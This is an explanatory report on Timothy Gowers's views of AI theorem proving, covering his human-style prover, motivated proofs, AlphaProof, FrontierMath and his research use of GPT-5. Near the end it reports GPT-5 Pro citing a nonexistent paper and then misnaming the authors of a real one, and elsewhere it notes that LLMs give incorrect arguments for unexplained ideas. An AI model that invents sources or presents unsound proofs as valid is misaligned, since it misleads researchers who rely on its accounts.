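# Timothy Gowers on AI theorem proving and its prospects in research mathematics

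## Who is Timothy Gowers, and what did he expect computers to do in mathematics?

Sir Timothy Gowers (born 1963) is a British mathematician at the University of Cambridge who also holds the chair of combinatorics at the Collège de France in Paris. In 1998 he won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, for research connecting functional analysis with combinatorics. Functional analysis studies infinite-dimensional spaces and the operations on them, while combinatorics studies discrete structures such as networks and sets of whole numbers. One of his results concerns arithmetic progressions, which are evenly spaced runs of numbers such as 5, 8, 11, 14. According to *The Work of William Timothy Gowers*, his proof for progressions of length four greatly extended an earlier argument of Roth's and hugely improved the previous bound. Gowers has worked for years on automatic theorem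 proving, the attempt to write programs that find proofs, and leads a Cambridge group devoted to it.

Gowers also tries out other people's AI systems and writes about how good they are at mathematics. Some come from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and he described his ties to it in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, September 2026). He has contacts in its mathematics group. The company has given him early access to some models, typically a few days before release, and free use of its Pro models afterwards, but has never paid him. He added that his Cambridge group gives him, if anything, a motive to be against AI, since language models now prove interesting theorems without the insights the group set out to supply.

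### Proofs, provers and search

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either a starting assumption or follows from earlier ones by a simple step. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, one assumes m = 2a and n = 2b, writes m + n = 2a + 2b, rewrites the right-hand side as 2(a + b), and concludes that m + n is even. Mathematicians writing for journals skip most steps this small and trust the reader to fill them in.

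A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the proof assistant spreading fastest among research mathematicians. As Kontorovich (2025) explains in *The Shape of Math To Come*, a person enters the proof line by line, and Lean accepts each line or reports an error, then displays "No goals" when nothing remains to prove. Lean can fill in some routine steps automatically, but a person or another program has to supply the argument.

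A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that might come next. A chatbot picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Kontorovich uses a calculation to explain why this is a problem for proofs. If each step of an argument independently has a 0.99 probability of being right, an argument of 1,000 steps is right with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. The calculation leaves out any chance that the system catches its own mistakes. It also holds the accuracy fixed, though Kontorovich thought this limitation might be temporary.

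Proving a theorem also requires finding the steps. Many moves are possible at each point in a proof, and each leads to further choices. The search tree is the branching set of all the sequences one could try. If ten moves were available at every point, a particular twenty-step proof would be one of 10^20 paths. Discarding eight of the ten moves each time would leave 2^20 paths, about a million. Discarding branches without exploring them is called pruning the tree.

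People prune their searches in ways that programs traditionally did not. Granville, in *Accepted proofs* (2023), gives the example of someone looking for a useful substitution in an equation. A computer may try very similar substitutions one after another, whereas a person may see from a single failure that a whole type of substitution (say, those where y is a linear function of x) cannot work, and skip the rest.

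Two traditions of automatic theorem proving developed in response to this difficulty. Machine-oriented theorem proving exploits the speed and memory of computers. Human-oriented theorem proving, which is Gowers's approach, aims for programs that find proofs by the steps a human mathematician would take, with as little search as possible. In *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, an undated lecture abstract written when his own first programming work was still preliminary, Gowers credited the machine-oriented approach with some notable successes, including a computer's proof of the Robbins conjecture, until then an open problem. But he called overall progress disappointing. Many problems that an averagely good undergraduate could solve were far beyond the best programs, and he thought the field had reached an impasse on some kinds of problem. He argued that a return to the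 human-oriented approach would be "essential" to get past it.

He later softened this view a good deal. After what he described as dramatic developments in AI, he gave a talk whose abstract appears as the Isaac Newton Institute's *What role is there, if any, for human-oriented automatic theorem proving today?* In it he still defended the study of how people find proofs, "but more tentatively". He also wrote that people "used to" contrast the human-oriented and machine-oriented approaches. The past tense seems right, because LLMs fit the old division badly. They depend on enormous computing power, as machine-oriented provers do, but they learned from proofs that people wrote, and nobody first had to work out how those people had found them.

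### Why anyone can find a proof at all

A theoretical puzzle underlies Gowers's preference for human methods. He set it out in April 2022 in *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*. He began from the result, which goes back to Alan Turing, that no algorithm can, for every mathematical statement, either find a proof or correctly report that none exists. On the face of it, this means mathematics ought to be impossibly hard.

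The argument uses the halting problem, the task of telling in advance whether a given program will eventually stop. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Suppose that an algorithm could decide whether any statement is provable, and that we give it the statement "program A halts". If A halts, the statement has a proof, because one can write out the program's run to its end. If A never halts, the statement is false, and a sound system of axioms has no proof of it. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, contradicting Turing's result. One can still search through all possible proofs in order of length, but the search never ends if the statement has no proof.

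Limiting the length of proofs removes that obstacle but creates another. There are only finitely many proofs of, say, at most a million symbols, so a computer could in principle check them all. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length, so the search would take far too long. Whether a much faster general method exists is a form of the P versus NP question. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in such a time. Proofs can be checked this quickly, and deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is as hard as any problem in NP. So if P and NP are different, as most specialists believe but nobody has proved, no practical algorithm can decide this for every statement.

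Yet mathematicians regularly find long and complicated proofs, and they do it, as Gowers stressed, with remarkably little backtracking.

Gowers answered that those theorems concern arbitrary statements, which nobody tries to prove. Mathematicians look at "only a tiny fraction" of what they could state, and the proofs they find have much more structure than the definition of a formal proof requires. He speculated that some short statements may have bizarre proofs, with no ideas in them, which nobody will ever discover because the search would take too long.

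Mathematicians do part of the selection before they start proving anything. In a piece on how they choose problems, Gowers (2023) points out that research takes a lot of time, so they have to judge which statements are likely to be true and which are likely to have easy proofs. Those who judge well mostly work on problems they have a good chance of solving. This partly explains why they seem to find proofs easily, but not how they choose the steps of a proof.

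Gowers was open about the fact that the answer as a whole suggests where to look rather than providing a solution. Saying that findable proofs have structure leaves open what that structure is, and he made this the central question of the project: what is it about the proofs people find that lets them find them in a reasonable time? *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (Azerbayev, 2022), a response to the 54-page document that accompanied the announcement, restates the programme in three parts. The first is to work out what distinguishes interesting statements with satisfying proofs from the rest of what one could formally derive, of which they form a small part. The second is to work out why people can feasibly find those proofs. The third is to use both answers to build a prover. Azerbayev expected work on the first two parts, which are theoretical, to be very fruitful.

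The puzzle also explains why Gowers did not want programs that found proofs through large searches, even where a computer could finish the search easily. He wrote that letting a program try "silly" options that no person would consider would avoid the question of how people prune the tree. He also wanted to explain inspiration. He had occasionally taken a proof containing an idea that seemed to come from nowhere and, after much thought, worked out a plausible account of how someone might have had it. He called the result a "justified proof"; this report calls it a motivated proof, meaning a proof presented so that the reader can see where each idea came from. He admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of one, and that mathematicians agree far less about what explains an idea than about what counts as a proof.

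A system that finds proofs without anyone knowing how it does so removes a practical reason for asking Gowers's question, but doesn't answer it. By September 2026 Gowers accepted that one of the main motivations for the group's work had disappeared, though he still thought that trying to understand how humans find proofs was interesting and valuable in itself.

### The forecasts of 2000 and 2022

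Gowers made his first prominent forecast long before he had a prover of his own. Around 2000, a group of leading mathematicians met in Tel Aviv to discuss the future of their subject, and he contributed the essay "Rough Structure and Classification" to the proceedings. In a section titled "Will Mathematics Exist in 2099?", as Kontorovich recounts, Gowers imagined a conversation between a mathematician and a computer "in two to three decades' time", or about 2020 to 2030.

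The mathematician in the dialogue asks whether, for any proportion δ greater than zero and large enough N, every set containing at least that proportion of the numbers from 1 to N must include a progression of length three, meaning three evenly spaced members a, a + d and a + 2d. The computer answers yes, taking d = 0, which makes the three numbers the same. When the mathematician says d may not be zero, it proposes a proof by induction, which he finds no help. The computer becomes useful when he asks for examples. It builds a set greedily, adding each number that does not complete a progression, and gets 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14, 28 and so on. It notices that large parts of the set are shifted copies of other parts, as in the Cantor set, a standard self-similar object.

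The computer derives a bound from that resemblance. Each time N triples, the number of members up to N only doubles, so the set contains 2^k of the first 3^k numbers. That is about N^0.63 of the first N numbers, or a proportion of roughly N^−0.37. Any theorem of the kind the mathematician wants must therefore require a larger proportion. Gowers commented that the computer is very helpful "while not doing anything particularly clever".

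The dialogue was part of a longer forecast. In 2000, Gowers saw computers as doing boring calculations for mathematicians. He expected databases of concepts and methods of proof to soon make them helpful with proving theorems too, without yet threatening anyone. In this "golden age", computers "would still do the boring bits for us" (quoted by The Decoder in *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, 2026), though those bits would be less boring than before. He did not expect this period to last, and predicted that within a century computers would be good enough at proving theorems that pure mathematical research would be "completely revolutionized".

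The date he gave the dialogue has held up well. In autumn 2025 Kontorovich found it "eerily similar" to conversations that mathematicians now have regularly with chatbots. In April 2026 Przybocki, Mackey and colleagues (2026) declared in *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* that the golden age was beginning, and their own work in part resembles the dialogue. They were studying networks that avoid two forbidden patterns so narrowly that adding or removing any one link creates one of the patterns. They had nine examples and asked ChatGPT for a general construction. It found that the number of points always followed the formula 6t − 11, where t is the size of one forbidden pattern, and after some steering from the researchers it found a rule that fitted all nine. Up to this point, ChatGPT's role matched that of the helpful assistant Gowers described in 2000. But a later version of ChatGPT then proved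 that the construction works, with essentially no human guidance, a step that Gowers's timetable places after the golden age. Another AI system turned a detailed version of the proof into more than 1,000 lines of Lean.

Gowers had long believed that a computer could do at least the easy parts of mathematics without a great leap in artificial intelligence. Between the two forecasts, he and Mohan Ganesalingam, then a research fellow at Trinity College, Cambridge, began writing a program to show this. Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013) presented the program as the first of a sequence and hoped that its successors would solve problems that no fully automatic prover had solved.

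The project of April 2022 was the larger attempt, with a grant from the Astera Institute for about three years in the first instance. Gowers described his approach as "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence": understand how people do a task well enough to program a computer to do it the same way. He knew that the method had gone out of favour. Researchers could train a neural network to tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats without being able to write down the rules for doing so. But Gowers named five areas in which he thought machine learning remained weak, all of them important in mathematics:

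- tasks that involve reasoning in an essential way;
- learning one task and then using that ability to do another;
- learning from a small number of examples;
- common-sense reasoning;
- anything that requires genuine understanding "as opposed to sophisticated mimicry".

After readers commented, Gowers added a bracketed correction to the post, saying that there had already been progress on some of these difficulties "of which I was unaware". So his case for the old-fashioned approach rested partly on a picture of machine learning that was already out of date when he published it. His claim about understanding is harder to test than the others because, as he conceded, a precise definition might be hard to give. He did not treat any of the five difficulties as permanent. He thought there might well be progress within a few years, and he could imagine a hybrid in which human-style rules cut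 the possible next steps down to a handful and machine learning chose among them.

Gowers had modest hopes for his own side. If others around the world joined in, he thought it not unreasonable to hope that "within a few years" there would be useful theorem-proving programs, perhaps not at research level but at least at the level of a first-year undergraduate. He thought a program that could solve only fairly easy problems might still be a valuable teaching tool if it could explain how it had come up with its proofs. He called provers that could solve difficult problems "a more distant dream" and put no date on them.

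## How does his human-style prover find a proof, and what became of the project?

### The program of 2013

The prover that Gowers wrote with Mohan Ganesalingam solved elementary exercises, most of them about metric spaces, which are sets of points with a distance defined between every two points. One exercise was to prove that the intersection of two open sets is open. A set is open if, for every point in it, all the points within some positive distance of that point are also in the set. In *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*, Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013) acknowledged that other programs could already solve problems like these. Their program was new because it wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and they could get it to do this only by making it work much as a person does.

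Ganesalingam and Gowers had a second reason for copying people. A hard problem leads to smaller problems, which lead to others in turn, so a program that does a lot of searching at every level soon faces an unmanageable search tree. They thought that building a prover for complicated, many-layered proofs would very likely require a deep understanding of how people avoid this.

They therefore gave the program no ability to backtrack. It applies the first move it can from a list ordered by priority, then returns to the top of the list, and it stops when no move applies. This restricts it to what they called routine problems, which people solve without consciously backtracking. The design came from Robert Boyer and J Moore, whose provers also tried the least risky step first. Boyer and Moore had been students of Woody Bledsoe, who took up human methods in the 1970s after finding that the dominant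 machine-oriented technique struggled with problems people find easy.

The program works down a list of possible moves, starting with the safest. Tidying up the statement of the problem closes off no options, so the program does it whenever it can. It then tries to deduce new facts from those it has, and after that to reason backwards from what it has to prove. Replacing a term such as "continuous" with its full definition is riskier, because it can rule out a shorter argument that uses the term as it stands. The last move on the list is to postpone the choice of an object. Ganesalingam and Gowers chose this order by working through many problems themselves and noting which step seemed right at each point. The program also deletes facts that it has used and no longer needs, because people tend to notice when a fact has served its purpose.

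The program had about 3,300 lines of code and took less than a millisecond on the eight test problems. But the user first had to supply a library of background facts suited to each problem. With too many facts, the program might prove that the sine function is continuous by citing the more advanced fact that it is differentiable, and with too few it stopped. When a referee tried it on a new problem about closed sets, it needed an extra rule to find a proof and a further fact to find a good one. The user was therefore doing part of the pruning by deciding in advance which facts might be relevant.

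In March 2013 they tested the program's prose on readers of Gowers's blog. An undergraduate and a PhD student, who did not know the purpose, each wrote out proofs for five problems that the program had solved. Gowers posted all fifteen write-ups, including the program's, with the three for each problem in random order. He asked readers to comment and to mark the write-ups for clarity and style. He did not mention a computer, and nobody said they suspected one. Readers usually preferred the human write-ups, though they criticized those harshly too.

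A second post revealed that a program had produced one of the three write-ups in each set, and readers voted on which one it was. Every problem drew at least 300 votes, and one drew more than 1,000. About half the voters picked correctly, compared with the third expected from guessing, and slightly under half of those who were right said they were certain. Many had noticed that exactly one proof in each set ended with the words "we are done". Ganesalingam and Gowers concluded only that the output was not obviously a computer's. They could not tell how many voters were used to reading proofs, and the experiment tested the program's writing rather than its ability to find proofs.

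The program could not argue by contradiction, prove that the limit of a sum of two sequences is the sum of their limits, or invent examples. Suppose one wants an infinite set of positive whole numbers in which no two different members add up to a third. The odd numbers work, since two odd numbers have an even sum, and so do the powers of 2. People find such examples fairly easily, but Ganesalingam and Gowers expected that programming a computer to find them the same way would take a lot of work.

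### From a problem to TRUE

The group that Gowers set up with the Astera grant began from the same design. *Outline of a proof-finding algorithm* (Gowers, September 2022) describes a basic version for newcomers. A problem state consists of hypotheses one may assume and targets one has to prove. A move type is a standard kind of step that turns one problem state into another. Each new state has to imply the one before it, so proving the new state also proves the old one. When the state becomes the trivial statement TRUE, the chain of states is a proof of the original problem.

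Gowers listed nine basic move types. Four are forms of reasoning: forwards from the hypotheses or backwards from a target, in each case with or without the help of a library fact. The other five are:

- expanding a definition;
- using an object that is already present;
- creating a metavariable, a placeholder for an object whose choice is put off;
- "peeling", which replaces a claim about every x by a claim about one arbitrary x;
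- rearranging logical connectives such as "and" and "implies".

His worked example is the statement that the union of two closed sets, A and B, is closed. A set is closed if every point outside the set has a ball around it that contains none of the set's points. The table combines some of the smaller moves, and d(x, y) is the distance between x and y.

| Moves | Hypotheses | Targets |
|---|---|---|
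| Starting state | A is closed; B is closed | A ∪ B is closed |
| Expand the definition in the target and take an arbitrary x outside A ∪ B | A is closed; B is closed; x is not in A; x is not in B | For some δ > 0, the ball of radius δ around x misses A ∪ B |
| Expand the definition for A and for B, and apply each to x | The ball of radius α around x misses A; the ball of radius β around x misses B | As before |
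| Turn δ into a metavariable and take an arbitrary y in the ball of radius δ | As before, and d(x, y) < δ | y is not in A; y is not in B |
| Reason backwards from each target | d(x, y) < δ | d(x, y) < α; d(x, y) < β |
| Reason backwards with a library fact: if a < b and b ≤ c, then a < c | None needed | δ ≤ α; δ ≤ β |
| Use a library fact: min(α, β), the smaller of the two, is positive and at most each of them | None needed | TRUE |

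A textbook might begin this proof with "let δ = min(α, β)" before the reader can see why. With a metavariable, the prover treats δ as already chosen and collects the conditions it must satisfy. This reduces the problem to finding a positive number no bigger than α or β. Gowers compared this to solving a quadratic equation, where one rearranges the equation until the solutions are obvious rather than starting with a value for x. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026) he noted that mathematicians do something similar when they write "where x is to be chosen later", though in published papers they mostly do it in simple cases.

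Priorities like those of the 2013 program pick out roughly this sequence of moves, but they don't determine which definition of "closed" to use. There are at least three standard definitions, and each leads to a sensible proof. Gowers suggested letting the user choose one, or having the program present several proofs.

### Why no object may come from nowhere

A proof can validly begin with "let δ = min(α, β)", but Gowers ruled this out as a move because there is no simple procedure for choosing δ "so that the proof works". Choosing well is a large part of the difficulty of mathematics, so a program that treated the choice as a single step would still have the hardest part of the problem to solve. A move may therefore use only objects that are already present or that earlier moves have built.

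This restriction was also meant to help define a motivated proof. Gowers calls an unexplained step that turns out to be exactly what the proof needs a "rabbit out of a hat". For example, announcing that 21 and 25 satisfy the equation x² − 46x + 525 = 0 is correct, but it doesn't explain where the numbers came from. Announcing that the left-hand side equals (x − 23)² − 4 is only slightly better. In a motivated solution, one starts from the fact that equations of the form (x + a)² = b are easy to solve, and looks for the a and b that put this equation into that form. Comparing coefficients gives a = −23 and b = 4, so x is 23 plus or minus 2. The hope was to find a list of move types that could produce a wide range of interesting proofs, but none that relied on a rabbit out of a hat.

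Allowing known theorems leaves a loophole, because a theorem can also be introduced without any explanation of how one would think to use it. *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (Gowers, 2022) gives the example of the Baire category theorem. In suitable spaces, this theorem guarantees that an infinite sequence of sets has a point in common, provided that each set is open and comes arbitrarily close to every point. Citing it without warning may finish the proof, but the reader will wonder how anyone thought of it. The theorem is a more natural choice if one has already shown that for each n some x has a certain property, and now needs a single x that works for every n. An experienced mathematician knows that this can often be done if, for each n, "almost all" x have the property, and the Baire category theorem makes one version of that idea precise.

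Gowers found this kind of experience hard to turn into rules. His best candidate was that using a theorem is motivated if one is looking for a particular improvement to the problem state and exactly one theorem in the library provides it. He suggested that if several did, the program should hide what they were and number them at random, so that users could not rely on knowledge the program lacked. He also conceded that motivating every move in advance might be "just unrealistic" and that the system would have to allow a small amount of search, though the 2013 program had allowed none.

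### Proofs without typing

Gowers did not write about the project on his main blog again for more than three years. In September 2025, he reported in *Creating a database of motivated proofs* that the Astera grant had paid for several PhD students and a couple of postdocs. The open collaboration he had hoped for in 2022 had mostly not happened, partly because the students needed work of their own for their theses. His new plan depended on outside help and had money from the AI for Math Fund, a $9 million philanthropic programme that had chosen 29 proposals.

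The plan was to collect motivated proofs and use them to train AI systems, a considerable change for a project that had started as an alternative to machine learning. Gowers now thought that the kind of data was a bigger problem for AI mathematics than the amount, because published proofs usually hide the thinking that led to them. He thought that LLMs had learned to do the same. Given a problem that was too hard, a model would often introduce a key idea without explaining where it came from, then give an incorrect argument that it worked.

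Gowers proposed "structured" motivated proofs because asking mathematicians how they had found their proofs would not be enough. He compared the memory of where an idea came from to the memory of a dream, which can fade within seconds, and an idea that is obvious to one person may not be to another. Contributors would build the structured proofs in an interface whose essential restriction is that they cannot type. They can select expressions on the screen, click buttons, choose from short menus, and accept or reject obvious suggestions. Someone who needs a particular formula has to generate it from what is already there, and the record of how they did so explains where it came from.

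The interface therefore needs a test for which theorems are obvious enough to suggest. Gowers's rule of thumb is that a theorem is obvious if it is among the first things ChatGPT suggests when given a prompt that doesn't give the answer away. He told ChatGPT that he wanted to show that a function f from the real numbers to the real numbers satisfies f(z) = 1 for some z, and asked which results might help. Although he hadn't mentioned that f was continuous, ChatGPT's second suggestion was the intermediate value theorem, which implies that a continuous function with values both below and above 1 must equal 1 somewhere.

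This test is convenient, but its results depend on what a particular model has learned, and models keep changing. A theorem that would have been a rabbit in 2025 may be among a later model's first suggestions. Gowers anticipated part of this problem. He expected that an LLM would occasionally suggest something far from obvious that happened to work, and he planned to pay moderators to check the entries.

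Other moves let the user ask a related question, for instance by trying a special case or dropping a hypothesis to see whether it matters. Gowers wanted to limit these moves too. Dropping the hypothesis that a function is twice differentiable is a purely logical step, but replacing it with a weaker condition would require an idea that the proof had not explained.

Gowers aimed to have the interface ready by the end of 2025 and about 1,000 entries by September 2027, a target he called quite ambitious. At the time of his talk at the end of March 2026, the platform was still a prototype, built mainly by Anand Tadipatri, a member of his group. The talk's abstract, *Towards a database of motivated proofs* (Gowers, 2026), describes it as working well enough for a live demonstration but "very preliminary" and lacking many of the features it would need. Gowers had promised a post about the platform's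 moves, but his three posts between April and August 2026 were on other subjects. By August there was no sign that the database had opened to contributors.

In the 2025 version of the prototype, an LLM carried out the moves, so a person had to watch for its mistakes. Gowers also wanted an interface with Lean running in the background, so that motivated proofs would also be checked. Jovan Gerbscheid, also at Cambridge, has partly achieved this. *Writing proofs by clicking* (Gerbscheid, 2026) presents a publicly available prototype in which the user constructs a Lean proof by clicking, without typing commands or theorem names. He recommended it especially for beginners. It shares the no-typing rule of Gowers's platform, but Gerbscheid offered it as an easier way to write proofs, not as a way to record how someone found them.

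Ed Ayers, who had worked with Gowers on theorem provers before the Astera project, built an earlier tool with more emphasis on explanation. He wrote the tool, HumanProof, for Lean 3, an older version of the proof assistant. His thesis, *A Tool for Producing Verified, Explainable Proofs*, describes how it produces both a formal proof and a version in ordinary language. To prove an equation, it breaks the task into smaller ones instead of trying rewritings by brute force. Ayers showed mathematicians its proofs alongside proofs in Lean and in natural language. They generally preferred HumanProof's format to Lean's, and their comments suggested that intuition and signposting mattered most for understanding.

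None of these tools is the useful automatic prover that Gowers hoped for in 2022. A person still chooses the steps in Tadipatri's and Gerbscheid's.

### Written rules or learning?

Azerbayev expected the prover to fail, writing on the day Gowers announced the project that any attempt to build a human-level prover out of hand-written rules had "an exceedingly low probability of success". He argued that researchers in vision, language and board games had all written rules, found a case the rules did not cover, and added another rule, only to find more exceptions. Machine learning had succeeded, he argued, because it lets a computer search for a suitable algorithm, including ones he called illegible, which are too complicated for any person to discover and write down.

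The central question is whether the human method of finding proofs is also illegible. Azerbayev thought it was, for two reasons. Playing Go well seems to need an illegible algorithm, and searching for proofs looks more complex than playing Go. And if the method were simple enough to write down, mathematics teachers would probably have found it, since teaching it directly would be the best way to teach the subject. Students still learn to prove theorems by doing a lot of exercises. He allowed that proofs might have a simpler structure than Go, which is roughly what Gowers was betting on, but thought it unlikely.

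Ganesalingam and Gowers also warned of a dead end, quoting Alan Bundy, who led a group working on human-oriented proving in Edinburgh. Bundy said that people who care only about results patch their prover with crude rules whenever it fails. They make fast progress at first, but eventually the rules conflict and the work stalls. In his view, a prover built on an understanding of proofs starts more slowly but can keep improving. Azerbayev agreed that piling up rules leads to a dead end, but his solution was to stop writing rules rather than to understand the proofs better.

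Machine learning has worked better in practice than the human-style approach. Its success disproves the 2013 expectation that building powerful provers would first require a deep understanding of how people control their searches. It doesn't settle whether Azerbayev was right that the human method is illegible, since LLMs can prove theorems without anyone having written that method down.

In September 2026, Gowers conceded that LLMs had removed a main motivation for the project, and wrote that his group had "had to swallow the bitter lesson". The phrase "bitter lesson" comes from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods that use growing computing power, above all search and learning, eventually beat systems built on researchers' knowledge of how to do a task. Gowers said that the group had always known this might happen to them, but that its speed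 had surprised them.

Motivated proofs may still be useful to people. In his March talk, Gowers described unexplained steps as a problem for mathematicians learning to do research, as well as for AI systems. The day after his September post appeared, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson published *If math is more than proof* (2026) on Terence Tao's blog. He suggested giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have traditionally earned.

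Gowers's own reason for carrying on was that understanding how people find proofs is valuable in itself. That reason does not depend on any such use, though he left the full argument for another post. His critic Azerbayev had agreed with him on this from the start, writing in 2022 that it would be unsatisfying to have a human-level prover and no understanding of the structure of the mathematics that people do.

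## What did he conclude from AlphaProof, FrontierMath and ChatGPT between 2024 and May 2026?

### AlphaProof

In July 2024, while his group was still working on its own prover, Gowers helped to mark solutions by AlphaProof, a very different prover from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. DeepMind had tried AlphaProof and a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which some of the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof worked on the other five.

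Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a combination of a language model and AlphaZero, the algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess and Go. Another model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement by searching through possible proof steps. Each proof that Lean accepted became training material, which made the model better at choosing steps for harder problems. The training continued during the contest, on variations of the contest problems that the system had generated itself. AlphaProof therefore learned which steps were worth trying from its own successes, rather than from handwritten rules for pruning the search tree, which Gowers's group was trying to develop. DeepMind published the method in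 *Nature* in November 2025.

Gowers and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that had selected the problems, marked the solutions under the IMO's rules. The two systems got full marks on four of the six problems and no marks on the other two. Their score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants had solved. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, Gowers's own field.

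Gowers was impressed that AlphaProof could come up with "a non-obvious construction", an ability he called "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". AlphaProof had used search and training to choose an object that makes a proof work, a step he considered too hard to treat as a single move in his own prover.

His main reservation was that AlphaProof needed more than 60 hours for some of its problems, although AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. He wrote on X, as quoted in Scientific American, that human competitors with that much time per problem "would undoubtedly have scored higher", though he expected the times to come down. His other reservation was that people had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. This matters less, because a translated problem still contains no hint of the proof. AI systems reached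 gold-medal standard in 2025 by solving five of the six problems, although Epoch AI (2025), an organisation that measures AI progress, noted that that year's contest had only one hard problem instead of the usual two.

### FrontierMath

IMO problems need only school mathematics. In November 2024, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, an OpenAI-funded benchmark of much more advanced problems. Specialists typically need hours or days to solve one. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author later wrote problems for the benchmark's hardest level, explains that every answer must be a single exact number with at least 20 or so digits. A computer can therefore mark the answers, and a lucky guess is almost impossible, but nobody checks the reasoning.

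Epoch AI showed some of FrontierMath's research-level problems to Gowers and other Fields medallists. Gowers said the ones he looked at were outside his area, all looked like things "I had no idea how to solve", and seemed to be at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems. AI systems solved about 2% of the benchmark at its launch. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the feeling was that scores would stay below 5% for years, but within months they were between 10% and 25%. By September 2026 they had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd, who expected faster progress than most people, had predicted only 32% by the end of 2026.

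Gowers had made no prediction about the scores, and his comment is weak evidence of how hard the problems were for specialists. A problem can baffle a mathematician from another field and still be fairly routine for someone who knows the standard techniques. He made a similar point in an interview with Epoch AI around the same time, suggesting that AI could apply techniques that are "at some fundamental level routine" but that most people cannot use because they lack expertise in the relevant subfield.

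In the same interview he imagined mathematics becoming more experimental, with the computer as a test tube: "you sort of stick the problem in the test tube and shake it around". He also expected that AI would eventually be able to do everything a human mathematician does, which "would take the human out of the loop". The interview includes no date from him. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed it would take about ten years, while Terence Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years.

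### Guess and check

In May 2025, Gowers gave a talk titled *Why are LLMs not Better at Finding Proofs?* at IHES, a research institute near Paris (Gowers, 2025). He published a written answer that September in the post that announced his database of motivated proofs.

Most problems have routine parts, which an LLM can write down because it has seen plenty of similar arguments. The difficulty comes when the proof needs an object with certain properties and there is no obvious way to construct it. The object might be a number, a network, or a lemma that splits the proof conveniently in two. One approach, which Gowers called "guess and check", is to propose an object, test whether it works, and repeat until one does.

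He thought published proofs teach LLMs to work like this because they make it look as though mathematicians do. The proofs leave out the failed guesses, how the author used each failure to change the next guess, and the reasoning that narrows the choice before anyone guesses. For example, a mathematician looking for a group with some property might notice that no Abelian group (one in which the order of combining two elements makes no difference) can have it, and so consider only non-Abelian ones.

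Guess and check often works well for a model trained on a great many proofs. LLMs had often surprised Gowers by easily finding an object with a property that was hard to satisfy. But the answers gave him the impression that the model had used a technique it had seen before and treated as standard.

He therefore predicted that current approaches would plateau. LLMs would become very good at questions that a mathematician with the right expertise and good instincts would find reasonably straightforward, but would struggle with everything else, including research-level problems, which experts "almost by definition" do not find straightforward. He said that this prediction depended on his picture of LLMs being right, and that his view could change because things were moving so fast. He also expected LLMs to find some relatively easy arguments that experts had missed, but he didn't think this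 would make them capable of research-level mathematics.

The weakest part of the argument is the phrase "almost by definition". Some problems are open because experts have tried hard and failed, but others are open because hardly anyone has tried. If there are many of these neglected problems, a system that can only find arguments experts would consider easy can still prove a lot of new theorems.

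The argument about data is stronger, and Tao made it too. In the interviews with Epoch AI, he said that AI systems were bad at learning from failed attempts, and that mathematicians "only publish our best proofs of our best theorems". But Epoch AI mentioned reinforcement learning as a possible way round the problem. OpenAI had trained its o1 model with this method, which rewards a model when its reasoning succeeds. A model trained this way can learn from its own failures, so it doesn't need published ones. Gowers mentioned reinforcement learning systems only in passing, and thought that much of his argument applied to them too.

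The people who set FrontierMath's problems already know the answers, so even a model that scores 94% may be doing only what some expert would find straightforward.

### GPT-5 as a research supervisor

Two months later, Gowers described his use of GPT-5 in a section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, which Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) published on 20 November. Half of its fourteen authors worked at OpenAI.

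Gowers had been trying to show that a sequence of functions converges, where each function comes from applying an operation T to the previous one. It would be enough to find a compact set containing all these functions, meaning a set in which every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. He considered the functions that stay below a Gaussian (a bell-shaped curve) and whose Fourier transforms do too. A function's Fourier transform shows how much of each frequency the function contains, so he meant the second condition to exclude functions that oscillate faster and faster.

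He asked GPT-5 whether this set was compact, and it produced a proof in 22 seconds. The proof used the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma, which he had not heard of, so he checked that it existed. He estimated that this saved him between one and three hours. In a thread on X he put the figure at roughly an hour, with a wide margin of error, and wrote that mathematicians seemed to have entered a "brief but enjoyable era" in which AI greatly speeds up their research but still needs them.

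One of the two research students working with him pointed out that he had asked the wrong question, because by a theorem of Hardy's the only functions satisfying his condition were multiples of the Gaussian. He asked GPT-5 about a looser condition, and it gave him a wrong counterexample, which he believed until he came to write up the episode. GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version, then showed why the counterexample failed and offered a proof that the looser condition does give a compact set. When he asked for details of one step, it cited a paper that did not exist. He complained, and it cited a real paper that seemed to contain exactly what he needed, but got the authors' names wrong. His students then noticed that he had assumed without proof that T never takes a function out of the set. Gowers still thought the models had greatly sped up the work.

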